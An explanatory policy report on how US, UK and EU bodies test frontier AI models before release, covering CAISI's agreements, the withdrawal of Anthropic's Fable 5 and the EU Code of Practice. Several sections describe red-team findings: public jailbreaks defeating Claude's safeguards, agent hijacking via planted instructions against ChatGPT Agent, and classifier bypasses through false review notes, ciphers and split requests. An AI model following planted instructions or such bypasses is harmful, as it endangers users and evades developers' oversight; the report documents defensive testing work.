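When testers leave, they take their skills and knowledge of AISI's methods. Those who stay may hesitate to antagonise a possible future employer, though there is no public evidence that this has softened any finding. AISI also hires from developers, and would know less about how they work if it refused to.

In the letter of 4 September, Onwurah also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from passing between the two.

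## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation: testing agreements from 2024 to May 2026

CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, has no power to require developers to submit their models either. It tests unreleased models under agreements with their developers, and some Chinese models without an agreement because their developers publish the weights. By May 2026, it had agreements with five American companies.

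### The agreements of August 2024

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first two agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. Each is a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of what two parties intend to do. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as not legally binding. They provided for access to major new models and for joint research on how to evaluate models and reduce their risks. The institute planned to work with its British partner to suggest safety improvements to the companies. When NIST announced the agreements, it did not say which models counted as "major", how early companies had to hand them over, or what would happen if they held one back.

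Like its British partner, the institute could offer companies government expertise on weapons and hacking, some of it secret. When it tested OpenAI's o1 model later that year, experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the hacking tests. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

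The companies may also have had a political reason to sign. California's legislature was about to vote on a bill to regulate AI development broadly, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024). SC Magazine reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the agreement and said it was "important that this happens at the national level". This suggests OpenAI preferred federal testing to state law, though his statement did not mention the bill.

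### The joint tests of late 2024

The American and British institutes used this access to jointly test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. They had a limited period to test each model and gave its developer their findings before the launch.

Each institute ran its own tests and compared the new model with earlier ones to see how much more it could do. Some tests were sets of questions, while in others the model worked as an agent, using software tools in a virtual environment until it finished a task or ran out of steps. Scientists also watched the models work. The main scores come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

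| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best earlier model | o1 | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

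Neither model was a dramatic advance on these tests. The clearest new ability was in cryptography, where o1 solved three challenges that none of the other models could. The smaller gaps may be due to chance, and scores from the two rounds are hard to compare. For example, the upgraded Claude scored 57% at improving a machine-learning model in the first round. In the second round, it was one of the models compared with o1, and the best score among those models was 49%.

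Early access can mean testing an unfinished model. The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The testers adjusted their prompts and added ways for the model to recover from errors, but they warned that a better-tuned version might score higher.

Of the American and British testers, only the Americans published biology results. Claude scored about as well as the earlier models on multiple-choice research questions, and in most cases well below human experts. When the testers gave it bioinformatics software, it sometimes beat the experts.

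The institutes tested safeguards only on Claude. American testers got past the built-in safeguards in most cases with jailbreaks that were already public, and British testers could do so routinely. Anthropic released the model anyway. NIST noted that other AI systems had the same weakness and that a developer may have further protections. It made no recommendation about releasing either model and reported no changes by either company. It published the results 28 days after Claude's release and 13 days after o1's, so the public could not use them to judge the decision to launch.

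### What the companies fixed after later tests

CAISI's later work had clearer effects. In July 2025 it tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer and websites for its user. CAISI used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version.

The testers found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections blocked them. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

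Anthropic gave CAISI and AISI early versions of the classifiers that guard its models, along with models at several levels of protection, from none to full. It also showed them the classifiers' scores for each attempt, so they could tell whether an attack was getting closer to success. The agencies found that a false note claiming that a human had already reviewed a request could get the request past an early classifier. Other attacks hid harmful requests in ciphers or broke them into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company patched the first weakness and improved its detection of the others, but does not separate the American findings from the British ones.

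Both accounts come from the companies, and NIST (2025) directed readers to those accounts for details of the improvements. OpenAI also wrote that ongoing work with an evaluator can achieve more than a single test before launch. Its case supports this, since CAISI attacked the released product.

### A new name and a narrower mission

The Trump administration repealed the 2023 executive order that had led to the institute's creation, but it kept the institute. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it in June 2025, he also made it industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. It stayed within NIST, and SSTI reported that its new tasks included making voluntary agreements with developers. The administration changed the name again in autumn 2026, during a campaign to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Does the Trump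 Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes that campaign.

The centre's mission now covers a narrower range of risks and gives more weight to international competition. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which contains the current version, directs the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre must also compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign models, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". It therefore both tests American companies' models and advocates for those companies abroad, which makes its independence harder to judge.

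The agreements probably survived because they were also useful to the new administration. Officials who rejected their predecessors' approach to AI safety still wanted to know whether a model could help someone attack a network or build a weapon, and how far ahead of China American developers were. The testing also had outside support. When Lutnick announced the change, MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, credited lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public with preserving the core mission. MacKenzie wrote for an advocacy group that favoured the work, so this is a sympathetic reading. The form of the agreements helped too, since a memorandum between a company and an agency can continue under new priorities without a vote in Congress.

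### Five companies and more than 40 evaluations

On 5 May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined the programme. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the older partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

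NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers "frequently" supplied models with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements allowed testing in classified environments, and experts from across government could take part or comment through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes. NIST didn't say how long testers usually had or whether any company had refused a request.

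By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased, but the public has seen few of the results. NIST had published at least five reports on particular models: two on the joint tests of 2024 and three on Chinese models. Of these, only the two joint-test reports covered models tested before release, and both were more than a year old. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often CAISI found something serious, or how often a company acted on it.

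### Testing Chinese models without the developer's help

CAISI publishes much more about Chinese models, as the AI Action Plan directs it to do.

The first report, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, came out in September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. On average, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents built on leading American models. With a common jailbreak, that model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%. Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates". Because his department had an interest in that conclusion, the methods behind such reports matter more than usual.

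NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, describes those methods in detail. CAISI ran the model on rented cloud processors with the settings DeepSeek recommended. To check that it had set the model up properly, it first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores. It also chose its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI adapted item response theory, a statistical method from school examinations. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. If ability equals difficulty, the model has an even chance. CAISI then found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds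 of solving a given task were more than ten times DeepSeek V4's.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own figures had suggested about two months. The difference came largely from tests that DeepSeek had not reported. DeepSeek V4 scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private software test that CAISI built, but 90% to 96% on a well-known set of science questions. CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

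An evaluator that downloads a model's weights gets the deepest kind of access without asking anyone, and can run the model as often as its budget allows. It still lacks the developer's own test results, training details, and access to the company's unreleased models.

This testing also starts late, after a model's release. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* appeared 36 days later. CAISI took 22 days to finish testing GLM-5.2, which Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released in June 2026, and published its findings nine days after that. By then anyone could have copied the model, and a developer cannot recall downloaded weights. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) adds that people who run such a model on their own computers can bypass even strong safeguards. The findings can still warn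 users and help defenders prepare.

Moonshot AI launched its next major model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which gave evaluators a short time to test it before then. CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment on 23 July, but the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few hacking tests. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Neither institute had any authority to delay the release of the weights.

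A developer can choose to delay a release. In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### Whether American companies could still refuse

After the May 2026 agreements, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that every major American frontier developer was taking part. Some observers concluded that the programme was now voluntary in name only. A company that stayed out would have had to explain refusing a test that its main rivals accepted. It might also have worried about sales because, according to NIST, CAISI had agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government,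 evaluate AI at the purchasing stage. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI went about 20 months without announcing a testing agreement, and they kept releasing models throughout. NIST's May 2026 announcement doesn't name Meta, so the announced agreements don't cover every major developer. CAISI could not fine a company for withdrawing, require it to submit a particular model or make it delay a release until testing was finished. NIST described the changes that followed testing as "voluntary product improvements".

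By May 2026 it had probably become difficult to refuse to sign a testing agreement, at least for a company that wanted good relations with Washington. But a company that had signed could still send a model late, allow only a few days for testing or ignore the findings, and CAISI had no legal power to stop it.

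## The US framework of June 2026: voluntary review backed by export controls

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government review of the most capable models. CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, could not make a developer delay a release. But on 12 June the department used export controls to force Anthropic to take down two models it had just launched. People have argued since then about whether the review is still voluntary.

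### Executive Order 14409

Alarm about hacking prompted the order. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. An early draft would have made review mandatory and allowed 90 days for it, according to The Next Web. Trump rejected that draft on 21 May because he feared it "could dull America's edge on AI technology".

The signed text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The tests were to include a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. Under the voluntary framework, a developer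 could ask whether a model in development was covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would receive it early.

The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead this work. They only have to consult the Commerce Department and NIST, so CAISI is not in charge despite its experience of testing models. The threshold depends only on a model's hacking ability, so a model would not be covered just because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

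Under the order, the government has access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to the trusted partners. Press reports often misdescribed this as 30 days before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have a model before everyone else. In principle, a covered model could stay with the government and a few chosen organisations indefinitely.

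The same part of the order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a supporting statute, and the order cites none.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order did not define a covered frontier model. It warned that dangerous models could escape review if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short. Companies that did take part might have to answer more probing questions about a model's architecture and training data.

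### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, before any framework existed. Both run on the same underlying model. Anthropic put Fable on general sale with strong safeguards and limited Mythos, which has fewer, to a small number of vetted partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent a total of thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

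Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to prompt Fable into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code showing how to exploit the flaw. Their report reached the government, and accounts of what happened next differ. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic's statement does not mention such a request. In it, the company complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

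Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own employees, could use either model. The company could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to the market the next day.

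By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government evaluators, and computing power for their tests. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to several conditions, including proactively looking for and addressing security risks. Anthropic had worked with government testers for almost two years, so some of this would probably have happened anyway, but it made the new promises while the government was deciding whether to let it sell its best product.

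### How an export control takes a model off the market

Export controls normally govern goods and technical information that leave the country, such as advanced chips sold to China. They can also apply inside the United States, where releasing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export".

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls, can impose a new licence requirement on one company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress that the bureau had not put the Anthropic letter through an interagency review and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

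Such a letter would stop some shipments by a maker of physical goods, but a developer with a global online service has to shut it down unless it can quickly get licences or verify users' nationality. The service has foreign users everywhere, including in American offices, and the developer usually cannot tell who they are. The rule about foreigners therefore took Fable away from Americans too. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argued that officials knew this would happen and wanted the model withdrawn for everyone.

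The legal basis for this is doubtful. Commerce relied partly on a statute that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and also on a rule about military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, found no precedent for using these grounds to cover every foreign person.

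Another difficulty is that users of Fable receive only its answers, not the model itself. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that remote access to software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a possible reply from Commerce, that access may give away some of the technology because foreign developers can ask a model a huge number of questions and train their own on the answers (distillation). The essay finds this argument weak because the deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein, a law professor, is more sympathetic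 to the government. He thinks some answers could themselves count as controlled technology if they help someone build tools for cyberattacks. But the letter restricted the models as a whole, not specific kinds of answers.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question. Even a developer that expected to win in court would have to keep its product offline while it waited for a ruling.

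### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to launch a new model, GPT-5.6, and had been showing it to officials for about a month. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked the company to restrict the launch. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its release.

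The limited preview began the next day. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer or to allow only about 20 partners at first. The administration cleared a wide launch on 8 July, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported the general release the following day. The government's request had delayed the general release by 13 days.

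OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and people who defend computer networks. It called the preview a short-term step towards wider availability while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

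Anthropic had made a similar complaint on 12 June. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Both companies were pressing the administration to replace case-by-case decisions with a fixed procedure, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026).

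### The secret framework

The administration announced on 3 August that the framework was finished, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The next day, officials went through it at the White House with more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

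*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reported that only the companies at the meeting would receive the details. Officials told them that the government would not, for now, seek to test open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Attendees were still discussing whether they needed another meeting, so it was unclear how final the framework was. The White House had also not put one official in charge. Shortly before the meeting, five Democratic senators had written to ask what standards the administration used to assess models.

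Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government had (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon released 132 pages of records, which revealed very little (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). That month the two sides also reached an agreement about the documents. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had since declined to produce the important ones.

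In a letter of 30 October, the government refused to release 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and included an index of them, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes. One record is the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government cited as the legal authority for the framework. The other 28 are messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that name the trusted partners cleared to receive a covered model before release.

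Those messages are the best public evidence of how the system works. They show that the government was clearing early recipients before OpenAI's preview began and was still clearing them six weeks after finishing the framework. The index does not show how many companies or models were involved, or whether the government rejected any partner.

### What refusal could now cost

A developer that turned down CAISI before June 2026 risked some goodwill and perhaps some government sales. After that, it also had to consider that Commerce might shut down its main product within hours. In July, a member of Congress asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. He replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the executive order.

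Handing over a model for 30 days causes a delay that a company can plan for. Refusing might have no consequences, but it might also lead to a shutdown of unknown length just after an expensive launch. A cautious company would usually accept the delay, and the government would not need to issue another letter. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that this was in effect a "soft compliance system" in which companies could not really refuse once the White House saw a national security risk.

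OpenAI's conduct only partly fits this account. It began showing GPT-5.6 to the government in late May, well before the letter to Anthropic, so it was already willing to cooperate. But it may have accepted much tighter limits on the launch because of what had just happened to Anthropic.

The threat of export controls gives companies less reason to cooperate if cooperation does not protect them. Anthropic let American and British evaluators examine Fable before its release and lost the product anyway. CEPA, a think tank, concluded that the US government had disabled a model it had already cleared. "Cleared" may be too strong, because an official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

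An evaluation could also provide grounds for an export control. When members of Congress asked Kessler who had assessed the risk from Anthropic's models, he named CAISI as the part of Commerce that does such work. A company that lends CAISI an unprotected model must now consider that the results could go to officials who can restrict the model. The results might also help the company by showing that a reported flaw is minor.

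### Licensing, security or punishment

Adam Conner makes the fullest case that the United States now has a licensing system, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress. He concedes that no single step created such a system, but argues that the steps together amount to one because the government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Transformer reached the same conclusion within days of the letter, and called the result "the worst version" of licensing because officials acted after release and without agreed thresholds. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked whether the government now had a "kill-switch" to use whenever someone reported a vulnerability.

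Officials' words support this reading. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The approval of OpenAI's customers, the clearance for its wide launch and the messages naming trusted partners also support it.

A developer can still release a new model without a licence unless it receives a letter like Anthropic's, and the administration has exempted open-weight models from review. No developer is publicly known to have been penalised for declining to use the framework. The government has therefore shown that it can act as a licensing authority for the leading closed models, but not that it will do so in every case.

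The administration's defenders see the suspension as a justified response to a security risk. Sacks said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable and accused Anthropic of putting sales of its consumer model ahead of safety. An export lawyer quoted in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* thought it was cautious to cut off access first and settle the technical questions later if officials believed the jailbreak gave foreigners dangerous abilities. The underlying danger was real. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 is better than any other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. An official also told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, which suggests the concern went beyond this jailbreak.

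The evidence on that jailbreak favours Anthropic. The company repeated the work in Amazon's report with weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, which found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but others can check it because those models are publicly available. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, Kessler's claim that the government acted on its own evaluation of the risks is harder to understand. The government has not published that evaluation.

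Other critics suspect that the decision was influenced by the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic earlier in the year over a contract for AI services on classified systems. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic was fighting in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls and wrote that they showed why the Pentagon was right to have "kicked" Anthropic out. The government also reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability.

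Some facts count against this explanation. The complaint came from Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic and so had little reason to want it punished. Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks, though a government intent on harming the company could have kept them longer. The White House also restricted OpenAI, which had no such quarrel, but did so by request rather than legal order. Hegseth's comments show that he was pleased with the decision but don't show that he took part in it. Conner, who is very critical of the administration, concedes that another administration might have done the same.

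These readings can all be partly true. Officials may have sincerely feared a security risk, acted more harshly because they distrusted the company, and so created something close to a licence. The effect on other developers does not depend much on the motive. It may be stronger if they think personal relations matter, since a company can then protect itself only by staying on good terms with the administration.

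### How secrecy affects participation

The government has some good reasons for keeping parts of the framework secret. A published threshold might help a developer tune a model to score just below it. The lists of trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that companies gave to the National Cyber Director, according to the index. But those reasons do not obviously apply to basic procedure, such as how a developer asks for a review, how long officials have to answer and whether the developer can appeal.

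Companies that were not shown the framework lack even this information. Officials largely left out open-source developers when they presented it, and a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish it (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Open-weight developers are exempt from the review for now, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. But these developers cannot tell how firm the exemption is, or what would happen if one of their models became as good at hacking as Mythos. A small company with a closed model may be worse off, because it could face review before seeing the rules.

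Just Security had predicted this problem in early June. The order named only AI developers as the government's partners in designing the framework and gave no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Large companies with good access to the White House could therefore help write the rules and choose who received new models early. The law firm A&O Shearman was already advising companies to approach the agencies "proactively" if they wanted to become trusted partners. The established developers did not get everything they wanted, as OpenAI's complaints show, but they at least had contacts in the government.

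Secrecy also makes planning harder. A developer sets a launch date, rents computing power and signs contracts months ahead. Under the order, it may ask the government whether a model in development is covered, but it cannot work this out alone because the threshold is classified. Planning is even harder for its customers. Businesses that had built products on Fable lost access to it overnight, and they cannot look up what could make this happen again.

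Foreign evaluators face similar uncertainty. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in October, lists as unresolved whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The framework may have been the reason for the White House's request in September that interrupted AISI's early access, but the public cannot check this. No published rule settles whether American agencies must test the next model before AISI can.

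## The EU AI Act: a legal duty, a signed code and the first enforcement

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers that sell in the European Union to assess and reduce the risks of their most capable models. These duties are public, whereas in the United States most developers have never seen the framework that may apply to them. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, gained the power to demand information, test models itself and fine companies that refuse. By early December it had sent formal questions to some developers but had announced no evaluation and no fine.

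### Which models the duties cover

The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

The duty to test applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as risk that comes with the most powerful models and could spread widely, for example through harm to public health or security. Officials cannot measure this risk directly, so under Article 51 they presume that a model has it if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that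 its model is less dangerous than the amount of computation suggests, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold that it considers equally capable.

Training computation is a crude guide to danger, since developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount. But developers can estimate before training begins whether a model will cross the EU's threshold, but not whether it will cross the American one, which is classified. The EU's rules also cover open-weight models above the threshold, while the American review doesn't. Developers of models that went on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply with the EU's rules, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

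Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and protect the model, and the computers that hold it, against attack. The article doesn't specify which tests to run or what result would make a model too dangerous to sell, and a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before a release.

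### How the Code of Practice fills in the duties

The Code of Practice supplies detail that the AI Act leaves out. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security is only for those whose models pose systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called that chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expected frontier developers to test and secure their models.

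A company that signs the safety chapter first writes a framework explaining how it will judge risks and how much risk it will accept. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, summarises the commitments that follow. For every model, the company considers at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It works out how each harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. If the risk is higher than its framework allows, the company must strengthen the safeguards or keep the model off the market.

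The company describes all this in a Model Report, which it should give the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale. The company updates the report when the risks change, and at least every six months for its most capable models. It has to publish only a summary, and only where that would help people assess or reduce the risks.

The AI Office therefore learns much more than the public does. But it is reading the company's own account of how the model compares with limits the company chose. The report may also arrive on launch day, too late for the Office to check it before customers start using the model.

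The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) calls evaluations "integral along the entire model lifecycle". A signatory should therefore test during development, just before launch and after release. That wording became important in the summer of 2026, when models that developers were testing broke into other companies' systems.

### When outsiders must do the testing

Article 55 lets a developer do all its own testing, but the Code, as the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises it, requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. A company can skip this step only if it has already shown that the model is about as safe as one that complies, or if it made a reasonable effort to find a suitable evaluator and failed.

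The exception for similar models mainly suits small updates. A company shows that its new model is similar to an older one partly by comparing benchmark scores, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It also needs detailed knowledge of the older model, which will usually be one of its own. A developer whose new model is clearly more capable than any earlier model should not be able to use this exception.

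The other exception depends on how many evaluators are available, and there are few. A company could create the shortage itself by offering too little time or money for any suitable evaluator to accept. It would have to justify the lack of outside testing in its Model Report, so the AI Office could at least object.

The Code also describes the access evaluators should get, which, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary, includes the model's internal activity, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. However, the Code only calls for "appropriate" access and, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't specify what this means in practice. One company could let evaluators inspect a model's internal activity while another offered only an interface without filters, and both could say they had complied.

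While the experts were drafting the Code, companies and safety groups disagreed about whether it should require outside testing. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, complained in March 2025 that the third draft still contained burdensome external risk assessments. Industry argued on legal grounds that a code meant to explain the Act should not add duties to it. Safety groups wanted outside testing to be mandatory because a company that tests its own models has reasons to be lenient. Both sides could cite the Act. Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, but one of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. As a compromise, the final Code makes outside testing the normal practice but leaves companies two ways to avoid it.

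### Who signed and who stayed out

Most of the leading Western developers signed the Code. The European Commission lists 21 companies that accepted the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller European companies with no frontier model, so the total is a poor measure of how much of the frontier the Code covers. No major Chinese developer is on the list, though the Act applies to any that offer their models in the EU.

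Google signed the Code while warning that it and the Act could slow the development and use of AI in Europe. The European Commission offers signatories a simpler way to show that they comply, and its *General FAQ* adds that they benefit from "increased trust". Much of the work was also familiar to companies that already tested their models and published a safety framework.

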